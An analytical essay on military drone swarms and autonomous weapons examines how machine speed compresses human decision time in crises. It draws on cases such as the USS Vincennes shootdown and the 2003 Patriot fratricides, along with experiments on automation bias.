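# Drone swarms and decision time in a crisis: how machine speed can narrow the margin between peace and war

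## Swarms, crises and the threshold between peace and war

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that coordinate and adapt as a group, with little or no human control of each one. The vehicles may fly, drive, or travel on or under water. Armed forces want swarms because one operator can handle many cheap machines and because software reacts faster than people do. That speed also worries many people who study war. In a crisis between armed rivals, leaders need time to find out what has happened and choose a response, and weapons that act within seconds may leave them less time to do so.

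It is not obvious that swarms narrow the margin between peace and war. A swarm might destroy a radar station in under a minute, but the government that owned the station does not have to decide on war in the next minute, or even the next day. The speed of the attack brings war closer only if the pressure on the radar crew to act quickly also leads to pressure on the cabinet. The central question about swarms in a crisis is how that happens and what can prevent it.

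### Swarms and mass drone raids

Journalists and officials use the word "swarm" for almost any large number of drones. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary on a Ukrainian defence news site, uses coordination as the test. By that test, a hundred drones flying pre-programmed routes together are only a large salvo. They come close to a real swarm if they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change their behaviour as a group. A clearer name for the salvo is a mass drone raid, meaning many drones sent at once on preset routes or under remote control that don't coordinate with each other.

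By this test, the best-known drone attacks of the war in Ukraine were not swarm attacks. Russia sends hundreds of Shahed-type drones, which fly to a target and explode, against Ukraine in a single raid. It adds decoys and varies routes and heights to overload the air defences, but Militarnyi finds no public evidence that the drones redistribute targets among themselves in flight. Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of 1 June 2025, in which 117 small drones launched from deep inside Russia struck bomber bases, also fails the test because the drones did not act as a group. The operation's ingenuity lay in eighteen months of planning and smuggling.

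The confusion predates this war. Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, pointed out that the drones at the 2018 Winter Olympics each flew a fixed pattern and never interacted. She also noted that a Turkish attack on a Syrian convoy, which the press called a swarm, used separately piloted aircraft. But she conceded that the line between swarms and other groups of drones is not always clear. Drones can follow a common timetable without exchanging messages, and to people on the ground they may look much like a swarm.

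The distinction between a mass drone raid and a swarm still matters in a crisis. In a mass raid, planners choose the routes and targets before launch or pilots steer the drones, so unless they malfunction, the drones do what somebody intended. In a swarm, software determines part of the attack in flight, so the government that launched it can say what it ordered but is less able to predict exactly what the swarm will do.

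Whether drones form a swarm is separate from whether they choose their own targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition follows a 2012 Pentagon directive, which *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) takes as its starting point. A single drone can be an autonomous weapon, and a swarm can use software to divide up its work while a person approves every attack, which specialists call having a human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the machine attacks unless a person stops it.

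Ships and bases have long had guns and missiles that can track and fire at incoming weapons automatically, because a missile or mortar attack can leave no time for a person to react. Altmann and Sauer call these systems automatic rather than autonomous. The systems are fixed in place or mounted on a ship or trailer, repeat pre-programmed actions within tight limits, and shoot at objects rather than people. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge a considerable grey area, since some defensive systems already fire back at the source of an attack.

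### How the members of a swarm coordinate

The oldest idea in swarm design comes from ants, birds and fish, which manage complicated group behaviour although each animal follows fairly simple rules and no leader directs the group. Drones that follow rules such as "keep ten metres from your neighbours", "match their heading" and "turn away from an obstacle" can move as a flock. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, traces how military planners took over this idea from the study of complex systems. They liked its resilience, since no single member is essential and the group can work with little communication. But the behaviour of the whole arises from many simultaneous interactions, so an engineer who knows every rule may still be unable to predict it. Hälterlein argues that a robotic swarm has this risk as well as the benefits.

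Local rules keep a group of drones together but do not locate the enemy. To do that, the drones share data, usually by radio. Each drone reports its position and what its camera has detected, and in a mesh network it also relays other drones' messages. Many transmitters close together used to interfere with one another, but Robert Tollast credits better signal-management software with easing the problem in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for RUSI, the London defence institute. Radio can still be jammed, so some designers are looking for ways to coordinate without it.

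The group then has to divide the work. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026), written by developers of such systems, describes software that works out which drone is best placed to continue a mission, based on location, payload and chances of survival. Suppose a scout finds a gun position and three armed drones are near. One is low on battery and another carries the wrong warhead, so the software gives the task to the third. If the defenders shoot that one down, the software repeats the calculation with the two that are left. No person needs to make either assignment, which accounts for much of the time saved.

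A person can intervene at several points but has fewer options as the attack proceeds. Before launch, people choose the area, the kinds of target and the data used to train the software to recognise them. During the flight, an operator can watch, redirect the group or refuse a target, as long as the radio link holds. Close to the target, the operator may be able to do very little. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, describes a demonstration in Maryland by the drone software company Auterion. The operator picked five patches on the image of a tank, lifted a red safety cover and approved all five attacks by pressing one button. Five quadcopters then flew the last 200 metres by themselves, each locked on to its own patch, and hit the tank with chalk charges. At an assumed 70 kilometres an hour, that final stretch would have taken about ten seconds.

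A stop command works only if the communications link to the drone does. Enemy jamming can cut that link in the middle of an attack, so a human on the loop can lose the ability to intervene. Designers who fear jamming may leave the link out altogether, which also removes the delay between a distant operator's command and the drone's response. The obvious substitute is to set limits in advance. Verbruggen describes a December 2020 test under the US Golden Horde programme in which two weapons chose among behaviours in a preset playbook, a method that might preserve some human control, but bombed the wrong target.

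### What forces had fielded by late 2026

When Verbruggen surveyed the field in February 2021, she found demonstrations but no true swarm on any battlefield. In October 2016 the US Department of Defense had shown 103 Perdix micro-drones flying as a group, and a Chinese partnership of academics and companies reportedly flew 67 drones in the same year. Hälterlein counted at least eleven states that had announced research programmes on military swarms by 2021.

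Five years later, the strongest example of a swarm in combat was small. The Ukrainian company Swarmer makes software that links drones of different types. In a typical mission, according to the technology news site The Decoder, one reconnaissance drone maps a route to a Russian position and two armed drones follow. The software selects which of the two attacks and when, and if one drone fails, the others take over its task. Firstpost, drawing on a 2025 Wall Street Journal report, said missions usually use three drones, with as many as eight on some missions and 25 in tests. The drones coordinate and adapt as a group, so they meet the definition of a swarm, though they are far fewer than the word suggests.

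Accounts of the human role in such missions differ. According to The Decoder, the operator selects an area and authorises an attack, and the drones then work out the timing and method. Fink and Westlake write that the operator examines what the drones have found, confirms the target and makes the final decision to engage. The difference is large, because approving a particular target keeps a human in the loop, while approving an area lets the software choose what to hit within it. Practice may well vary between units. Fink and Westlake also report that Swarmer's software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, but they do not say how many of these involved several drones working together, so the figure is not a count of swarm attacks.

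Much else that companies and ministries present as swarming is one person running several machines. RUSI calls this single-operator, multi-platform operation and considers it the best description of current technology. Tollast judged in 2026 that live-fire trials had demonstrated swarms "to an extent", but that nobody had used them on a meaningful scale in Ukraine. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes one system with a single operator. The operator marks an area on a map, software calculates routes that avoid collisions, the drones fly there without satellite navigation, and the operator takes manual control of each in the final minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month using this method. The ministry mentions no exchange of tasks among the drones, so this is automation rather than a swarm. Mukhina's *One pilot, five bombers*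 (2026) reports that the Ukrainian unit Lasar's Group has likewise given one pilot five bomber drones, chiefly to save manpower.

The United States was working on both the number of drones and their coordination, through separate programs. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that in September 2026 the Pentagon planned to buy about 60,000 small drones from the winners of a competition. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays a November announcement about the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, a program still in development that is meant to let one operator direct a mixed fleet as a team. Whether that fleet will be a swarm depends on how much the vehicles coordinate with one another without the operator's direction.

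The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt advertised an uncrewed combat aircraft that would manage up to ten small drones, reassign their tasks in flight and let one replace another. As described, this would be a swarm, but Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, found no evidence that anyone had fielded it. The Ukrainian soldiers CSIS asked knew of no such use.

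The V2U, a small Russian attack drone, is the doubtful case. Bondar considers it likely to be fully autonomous. It carries a commercial Nvidia minicomputer and image-recognition software, and the ones Ukraine recovered in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of contact with an operator. The drones fly in groups of six or seven at staggered heights, and if air defences hit one, the rest reportedly take evasive action and regroup. They have coloured markings on their wings, and Bondar suggests that each drone may use its camera to recognise the others, though she says this is an inference. Recognising each other this way would let them coordinate without a radio signal that could be jammed.

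The most striking report about the V2U needs even more caution. In May 2025, seven of the drones reportedly circled over a Ukrainian village and then dived at cars and people in its market. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* traces the story to a single Ukrainian observer. Bondar takes it as a sign of group-level decision-making, but she also notes that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still contained mobile-network modems, so a remote operator may have been involved in the May attack. The public evidence is not yet conclusive, but if the reading of the wing markings is right, the V2U is both a swarm and an autonomous weapon, and the most important system in this group for the study of crises.

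Evidence for autonomous attacks without swarming is better, although both leading cases have gaps. In June 2026 Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, revealed a test from about two years earlier in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut with instructions to destroy everything they encountered (Small Wars Journal, *Line Crossed?*, 2026). He said there was "no connection to the drone at all" (Tom's Hardware, *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*, 2026), so nobody watched the attack. Piloted drones later found a couple of dead Russian soldiers, and the company concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them (InternetUA, *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, 2026). The account comes from the manufacturer, concerns a single trial, and includes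 no sign that the ten drones coordinated.

The other case has physical evidence behind it. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that, according to Ukrainian officers and investigators, Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to that gas station, and its software then picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Investigators found no antenna, and the code in the onboard computer showed what kinds of object the software had been trained to attack. Nvidia confirmed the type of computer from photographs of two other wrecks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) adds that about six drones flew together and that none transmitted radio signals. Several drones with similar instructions would be expected to fly this way, and nobody has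 reported coordination among them. The drone still counts as an autonomous weapon, because its software chose what to hit at the place a person had selected. According to its former defence minister, Ukraine has been testing its own AI target selection in Crimea.

By late 2026, no state had shown hundreds of armed vehicles coordinating in combat. Forecasts of how large swarms would behave in a crisis combine features that exist separately: the large number of drones in the Shahed raids, the coordination within Swarmer's groups of three, and the machine-selected targets in Zaporizhzhia. Combining them is plausible, and several programmes aim to do so, but the combination has not yet been tested in a crisis.

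### Crisis stability and the kinds of escalation

The terms for judging the effects of such weapons come from the Cold War. In 1985 the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, defined crisis stability as the degree to which the characteristics of strategic forces might reduce the incentives to start using nuclear weapons in a crisis. Under the same definition, which Altmann and Sauer quote, a weapon is destabilising if it gives a government in a crisis strong new reasons to launch a nuclear attack, above all a hasty one, before anyone can gather reliable information and compare the alternatives.

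In a crisis, a government may be tempted to strike first because doing so brings an advantage, or to strike soon because waiting is dangerous. The standard Cold War example, the missile with several independently aimed warheads, created both temptations. One such missile could destroy several enemy missiles on the ground, which gave an advantage to the side that fired first. Because warheads could arrive in 10 to 30 minutes, the other side felt pressure to launch its own missiles on a warning alone.

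The 1985 definition concerns nuclear forces, but a broader one is more useful for swarms. Crisis stability can then be defined as the degree to which the forces on both sides leave neither with a reason to attack first or in haste during a crisis. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe is a precedent for this extension because, as Altmann and Sauer note, it set out to eliminate the capability for surprise attack with conventional weapons. However, a country that loses an airfield to drones has lost much less than one that loses its nuclear deterrent, so it can wait and see at less risk.

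Instability is a condition, and escalation is what may come of it. Strategists commonly distinguish three kinds by what lay behind the act:

- Deliberate escalation is a step up in violence that a government chose and meant as such. A government bombs an airfield to show its rival that it is ready to go further.
- Inadvertent escalation is a deliberate act that the other side takes as a step up in violence, though it was not meant as one. A navy sends unarmed drones to watch an exercise, and the neighbour takes them for the opening of an attack.
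- Accidental escalation is a step up in violence caused by a malfunction, an error or an unauthorised act. A navigation fault sends an armed drone across a border, where it hits a barracks.

These categories describe the causes of an attack, but the side under attack sees only the effects. The damage to the barracks is the same whether a minister ordered the strike or a misunderstanding or faulty sensor caused it. Autonomous weapons add a case that is neither quite deliberate nor quite accidental, in which correctly working software picks a target that fits its instructions but that no commander foresaw.

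### The threshold and the two clocks

The most important escalation in a crisis is the one that takes rivals across the threshold between peace and war, the point at which a state treats an event as the start of war and responds with sustained force. No one can locate this point exactly. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an "armed attack" but does not define the term, and governments often prefer to keep their own limits vague, since a rival who knew the exact line could safely do anything just short of it. Whether an event crosses the threshold also depends on the circumstances. A drone that destroys an unmanned radar post may bring only a protest in a quiet year, but if both armies have mobilised, the same loss may look like an attempt to blind the defences before an invasion.

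The threshold between peace and war is a matter of judgement, so the time available to make that judgement is important. Decision time is the interval between the first sign of a possible attack and the last moment when a response would still be useful. In a crisis, tactical and political decision times run at once. Drone operators, ships' captains and air-defence battery commanders have seconds or minutes to decide whether to fire. The government normally has hours or days to check reports, consult allies, call the rival government and decide whether it is at war.

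Nuclear missiles nearly forced political leaders to decide as fast as battery commanders. Warheads could arrive in as little as ten minutes, so a head of state who wanted to launch on warning had to make the gravest political decision within minutes. Today's drones do not create the same physical deadline, because their warheads are small and a large state can usually absorb the damage. If swarms shorten the time leaders have to decide, they do so through human arrangements and expectations.

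Delegation, the most direct of these, means giving a machine or a lower commander advance authority to use force. If air defences cannot wait for ministers to decide, a government has to settle beforehand, in orders and software settings, when they may fire. It then makes the political decision before the crisis, without knowing the circumstances. Competition encourages such delegation. Bob Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, said in 2016 that Washington would delegate authority only for things "that go faster than human reaction time", such as cyber or electronic warfare. Altmann and Sauer report that he added that Washington might have to reconsider if a rival were more willing to trust its machines.

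Events can also put pressure on a cabinet. Two automated forces might exchange fire before anyone can intervene, and ministers would then start deliberating with ships already burning. In the extreme case, called flash war, automated forces escalate to war before people can act. Leaders may also feel pressure before any fighting starts. If they believe that a swarm could cripple their air force in minutes, they may consider using their aircraft before they lose them. Analysts describe that temptation with an action threshold, the probability of enemy attack above which striking first looks better than waiting.

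Drone swarms do not inevitably narrow the margin between peace and war. A government can refuse to delegate decisions to machines, or delegate only the defence of a ship or base against incoming weapons. It can treat the loss of machines as a matter for compensation. It can also agree with its rival on confidence-building measures, such as a hotline or advance notice of exercises, to lower the risk of misreading. Speed at the tactical level can even give leaders more time. If automated defences shoot down an entire raid before it does any damage, leaders have no deaths to answer for and less reason to hurry.

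## How swarms use up the time for a human decision

When a drone or missile approaches a ship or a base, the defenders have to get through a chain of steps. A sensor detects the object, an operator or a computer identifies it, somebody reports it to the commander, the commander decides and gives an order, and a weapon carries the order out. The distance at which the sensor first picks up the object, divided by the object's speed, gives the time for the whole chain. Whatever the other steps use comes out of the time for judgement:

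time for judgement = (detection distance ÷ speed) − time for the other steps

In this invented example, a hundred drones fly towards a base at 50 metres a second, or 180 kilometres an hour. If radar detects them 10 kilometres away, they arrive 200 seconds later. A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to judge each target can judge 20 in that time, so the base needs five supervisors to judge all hundred. If hills hide the drones until they are 2 kilometres away, they arrive 40 seconds after they are detected. Each supervisor can then judge only four, so the base needs 25 supervisors.

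This calculation leaves out the time needed for detection, reporting, the order and the interceptor's flight. If these steps together take 20 seconds, the base loses only a small part of its available time at 10 kilometres, but half of it at 2 kilometres.

| Detection distance | Time to arrival | Supervisors for 100 drones, other steps ignored | Supervisors for 100 drones, other steps taking 20 seconds |
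|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 200 s | 5 | 6 |
| 5 km | 100 s | 10 | 13 |
| 2 km | 40 s | 25 | 50 |
| 1 km | 20 s | 50 | no number is enough |

Halving the distance cuts the defenders' time as much as doubling the speed does, which is one reason for interest in keep-out distances between rival forces. Large numbers can also reduce the time for each decision. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second and comes into view at 10 kilometres leaves 10 seconds, enough for one supervisor to make one judgement. A hundred slow drones that take 200 seconds to cover the same distance leave a lone supervisor two seconds for each. Decoys take up as much of this time as armed drones do, unless someone can recognise them at a glance.

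The example assumes that all the drones arrive together. If they came ten seconds apart, one supervisor could in principle judge every one of them. The load on a crew therefore depends on how many drones arrive in the same few minutes, and monthly totals are a poor guide to that. Kasapoğlu reports in *Ukraine's Drone War*, a Hudson Institute study, that Russia launched more than 8,000 Shahed-type drones and decoys at Ukrainian cities in May 2026, about twice as many as a year earlier. That averages around 260 a day, but planners can time a mass raid so that the drones arrive at once. A swarm can also regroup on the way, so a supervisor who has worked out where a drone is heading may have to start again.

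### From approving each shot to supervising the machine

With five supervisors, a base could have a person approve every shot. Finding 25 supervisors would be hard, and so would dividing the targets among them quickly enough that no two people worked on the same drone. The commander could instead ask one person to approve the whole group at once. This would save nearly all the time, but the approval would also cover any friendly aircraft flying among the drones.

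Another option is to put the human on the loop. Patriot, the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles, allows both arrangements. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, explains in *Patriot Wars* that its semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop and its automatic mode puts one on the loop.

A supervisor who needs 10 seconds to recognise a mistake needs them whether the job is to approve each shot (human in the loop) or to veto it (human on the loop). The mode only determines whether targets that nobody has time to examine get through (in the loop) or are fired at (on the loop). In the example, a lone supervisor at 2 kilometres can judge only four of the 100 drones. With a human on the loop, the defence against the other 96 is fully automatic, even though the base officially has human supervision.

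If only enemy aircraft are in the sky, the base is safer firing at targets without examining them, but doing so is dangerous when other aircraft are present. Altmann and Sauer point out that machines might shoot friendly forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a reason of their own to keep people involved in decisions to fire. The pressure to automate is therefore strong, but armed forces can resist it.

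Patriot's history shows how that pressure can prevail. According to Hawley, the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for intercepting the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly and civilian aircraft, where its software handled ambiguous cases badly. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. Then, in the 1991 Gulf War, crews had to engage Iraqi ballistic missiles, which left too little time for a person to take part in each step. Because those engagements appeared to succeed, the Army relied on automatic operation afterwards.

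Attackers face much less time pressure. Ukraine's explosive sea drones can take from under four hours to nearly twelve to travel from Odesa to Sevastopol, depending on their speed. According to Kasapoğlu, satellite links kept their operators in control throughout, which let Ukraine fight sooner than if it had waited for a fully autonomous boat. An attacker can usually choose when to begin and may run short of time only in the last stretch, whereas a defender has only the time left after a sensor first detects something.

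### One airliner and seven minutes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 near the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most advanced naval air-defence system in the world, and its crew had far longer than 10 seconds to judge whether the aircraft was a threat.

According to the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection and the decision to fire. The early steps took nearly half of that time, and Captain William Rogers first learned of a possible threat about 3 minutes and 40 seconds before his decision, according to a figure from the report published in the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He declined to fire at 20 miles because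 the ship had picked up no military radar signals from the aircraft. That left him less than a minute to make the final choice as the aircraft came within ten miles.

Rogers had to deal with other threats during the same minutes. The Vincennes was fighting at least two groups of Iranian gunboats, and one of its guns had jammed. Rogers kept his own display on the boats and relied on what his officers told him about the aircraft.

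The information Rogers received was wrong. An operator had picked up a military identification signal, probably from another aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and attached it to the airliner, so everyone took it for an F-14 fighter. A sailor looked for the flight in the timetable and missed it. In the last minute and forty seconds, officers reported that the aircraft was diving towards the ship, when it was climbing. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a US Navy history, traces part of this error to a track number. Rogers asked about the contact under a number that the computer had since given to an American jet, which was descending far away over the Gulf of Oman. The captain of a nearby frigate had concluded that the aircraft was civilian, but he assumed that the Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his view.

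After consulting a psychiatrist and a physiologist, the investigators suggested a different explanation for the altitude error, that men who already expected an attack had unconsciously fitted the data to it. The two explanations are compatible, since a crew that expects a dive is unlikely to question a report of one. Senior officers disagreed about how much the error mattered. General George Crist, the regional commander, thought the last report of a dive might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, given the other uncertainties and the little time left.

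In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) argue that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew distrusted the system and rejected the identification. The investigation supports only part of this account. Crowe wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it was tracking, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. The system did have the correct altitude and a civilian transponder code, but the crew misread or discounted them. The officers did not get the accurate data to the captain in a usable form in the time they had.

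### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft after the system had misclassified them or their surroundings. The first was a British Tornado descending to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March 2003. Its flight path matched the pattern in Patriot's software for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's screen showed such a missile coming straight at the crew. The Tornado's transponder did not respond when the battery challenged it, most likely because its power supply had failed without warning the pilots.

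The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). They fired, and both airmen in the Tornado died. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft when its flight path changed. But the US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The software's criteria also covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the ones Iraq was known to have. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found the crew had acted within the rules.

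Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so that someone could check again before the system fired, but another shootdown followed. According to Hawley, radar interference created a false ballistic missile track, and a battalion-level officer ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 instead of a missile, and the pilot died. The extra human check had depended on one switch, and the officer either did not know or did not remember what would happen when his crews turned it.

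This record looks worse when measured against engagements than against friendly flights. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the human side of the system's design, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units. Nine were against enemy missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft had flown some 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. Even this lower rate does not excuse the system, because an automatic defence may err only very rarely when there are thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. The board considered Patriot's largely automatic procedures suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to the skies over Iraq.

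Hawley says automation bias, over-reliance on a machine's output, helped cause the shootdowns, but he places most of the blame above the crews. Tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, yet these findings did not reach the training courses, which drilled routines and gave little practice in judgement. The Army had also put inexperienced people in key positions. A general who asked him for help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In his 2017 account, Hawley doubts that people can reliably supervise a complex automated system, because they are poor at staying alert for long periods and keeping track of the wider situation.

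After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, so Hawley concludes that the decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, no more missiles came. Requiring human approval again made friendly aircraft safer but weakened the defence, and a base under threat from a swarm would face the same trade-off.

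Forces under drone and missile attack still misidentify aircraft. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December 2026, after Iranian forces had launched drones and missiles near the Strait of Hormuz. He also lists three American F-15Es that Kuwaiti air defences shot down in March 2026 and an F/A-18 that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down in December 2024. Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*, notes that the F-16 investigation is still under way. These incidents are not yet evidence that automation or too little time to decide caused the mistakes.

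### Experiments on automation bias

We cannot learn from accidents how often people follow a machine's bad advice, because nobody investigates the cases where they correctly ignored it. In the most relevant experiment, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Each cadet saw a series of aircraft and had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. A supposed team member, described as either an AI or a human analyst, then gave an opinion that was right or wrong at random, and the cadet could keep or change the answer. The comparison group was 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries, who had done the same task in 2022.

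In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and knowledge of AI, the predicted rates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told that the AI had been tested extensively, and in 4.6% when told that testing was still going on. This information made almost no difference among the public.

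The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and treats this as a sign of distrust. The figure is probably too high. It is based on 516 trials for the cadets and 1,592 for the public, and these totals are close to the number of all the easier rounds with AI advice. They therefore seem to include trials in which the person's first answer already agreed with the AI, so there was nothing to reject.

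The cadets' low rate of automation bias is encouraging, but they were tested under easier conditions than a swarm attack. They judged one aircraft at a time and had to form their own opinion before receiving the machine's recommendation, so they could follow bad advice only by changing their answer. A human on the loop follows bad advice by doing nothing, and the experiment did not measure such errors. The cadets' training may explain their better results, though the groups also differed in other ways and took the test three years apart.

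Evidence on time pressure itself comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the share of tumour cells on 20 tissue slides, first alone and then with an AI's help, and with and without time pressure. It counted automation bias only when the person's own estimate was right, the AI's was wrong, and the final answer was wrong. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the same question, this pattern occurred in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but did make the consequences worse, since performance fell further than the shortage of time alone would explain.

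A rate of 7% or 8% per decision adds up over a raid. If 10 of the machine's judgements were wrong and a supervisor had an 8% chance of going along with each, the chance of at least one uncorrected error would be about 57%, assuming the errors were independent. This also assumes the supervisor has time to check all ten. Better software would reduce the number of errors, but it might also make people less watchful. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

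### When faster machines give people more time

Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that the same software that rushes human decisions can also give people more time to make them, as in nuclear early warning. A missile's flight time is fixed, so if software recognises the launch sooner, leaders have more time to decide. They can then deliberate instead of relying on snap judgement, and they feel less pressure to strike first on what may be a false alarm. Horowitz adds that armed forces want weapons that work and leaders want to control escalation, so neither has much reason to hand nuclear decisions to unreliable software.

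Horowitz offers this as a possibility but also describes the opposite one. If AI makes conventional war faster, a government may fear losing before it can decide anything, and may plan to launch on warning or delegate the decision in advance. Leaders who trust the software too much may not use the extra minutes to check it, while those who trust it too little may ignore a correct finding that an alarm is false. He expects the more dangerous kinds of automation mainly from states that doubt their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. He acknowledges that there is very little evidence so far.

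Crowe had made a similar argument about Aegis in his 1988 comments for the Department of Defense. Aegis's long-range radar normally gave a crew more time to gather data and make considered judgements, but it could not do so near Bandar Abbas because the airliner took off so close to the ship. Defences against swarms have the same limit. Better software can detect a drone earlier in its flight, but the flight is short if the attacker launches from a lorry just outside the base.

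When the drones are still some distance away, sorting them may help more than speed. Suppose the software in the earlier example could reliably classify 90 of the hundred drones and pass the 10 doubtful ones to a person. At 10 kilometres, one supervisor would have 20 seconds for each, and at 2 kilometres, three supervisors would be enough instead of 25. The weak point is reliability, since Patriot's software did not present the Tornado as a doubtful case.

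Even when accurate software saves time, people may not get longer to decide. Defenders have good reason to fire sooner instead, since an early shot meets the target farther away and leaves time for another if it misses. Crowe gave this as one reason Rogers could not let the aircraft come much closer than ten miles. A commander can also use the time to handle more targets. Kahn and colleagues report that in the war with Iran, the American Maven system gave senior commanders information within minutes that used to take hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short period. They do not report whether anyone spent longer considering each target.

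A human can use the saved seconds if orders reserve them, for instance by telling a crew to hold fire until the last moment when a shot would still work. The person also needs something useful to do in that time. The crew of the Vincennes could have called the frigate whose captain believed the aircraft was civilian. In the Tornado case, the crew had a minute, and waiting would probably have been enough, but they had been trained to shoot quickly.

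Governments benefit less directly. Twenty extra seconds might double a battery commander's time to think, but ministers need far longer. They gain time if surveillance gives warning minutes or hours before the swarm arrives, or if the battery commander uses those 20 seconds to avoid shooting down an airliner.

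## How two automated forces can escalate each other

The crews of the Vincennes and the Patriot batteries fired at aircraft that were not attacking them, and nobody fired back. But if one side mistakenly fired at a rival's automated force, the rival's software might return fire at once. The first side's machines would then be under real attack and might fire again before anyone in either capital had heard of the mistake.

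### Two swarms and a glint of sunlight

Altmann and Sauer described such a case in 2017. Two governments are in a severe crisis, and each believes war could break out. Their swarms operate close together under software control, because at short range a side that waited for a person to decide might lose its machines.

Suppose a sensor in one swarm mistakes a glint of sunlight for the flame of a rocket. The software has a fraction of a second to make the drones evade or to attack before it might lose them. If it attacks, the second swarm's sensors detect real weapons approaching and its software counter-attacks, so the first swarm now has a real attack to respond to.

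This sequence requires an error only at the first step. After that, each side's software correctly detects an attack, and an investigator who examined the second swarm afterwards might find no fault in it. Better sensors would make the initial error rarer, but they would not stop an exchange that had already begun.

Evasion is also risky. Altmann and Sauer count sudden, unexpected moves and simple malfunctions among the false signs that could trigger escalation. If a hundred drones scatter to avoid a rocket they detected by mistake, the other side's software may classify the movement as the start of an attack.

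A swarm might also catch the mistake. A glint is usually visible from only a few angles, so drones that share what their cameras detect could compare views and discard it. But the comparison takes time, and the side that skips it reacts sooner. Early-warning systems in the Cold War also raised false alarms. One mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for an attack, and another raised an alarm after someone fed it a training tape by accident. People checked and found the alarms false, but they had 10 to 30 minutes before missiles could arrive, and several hours for bombers.

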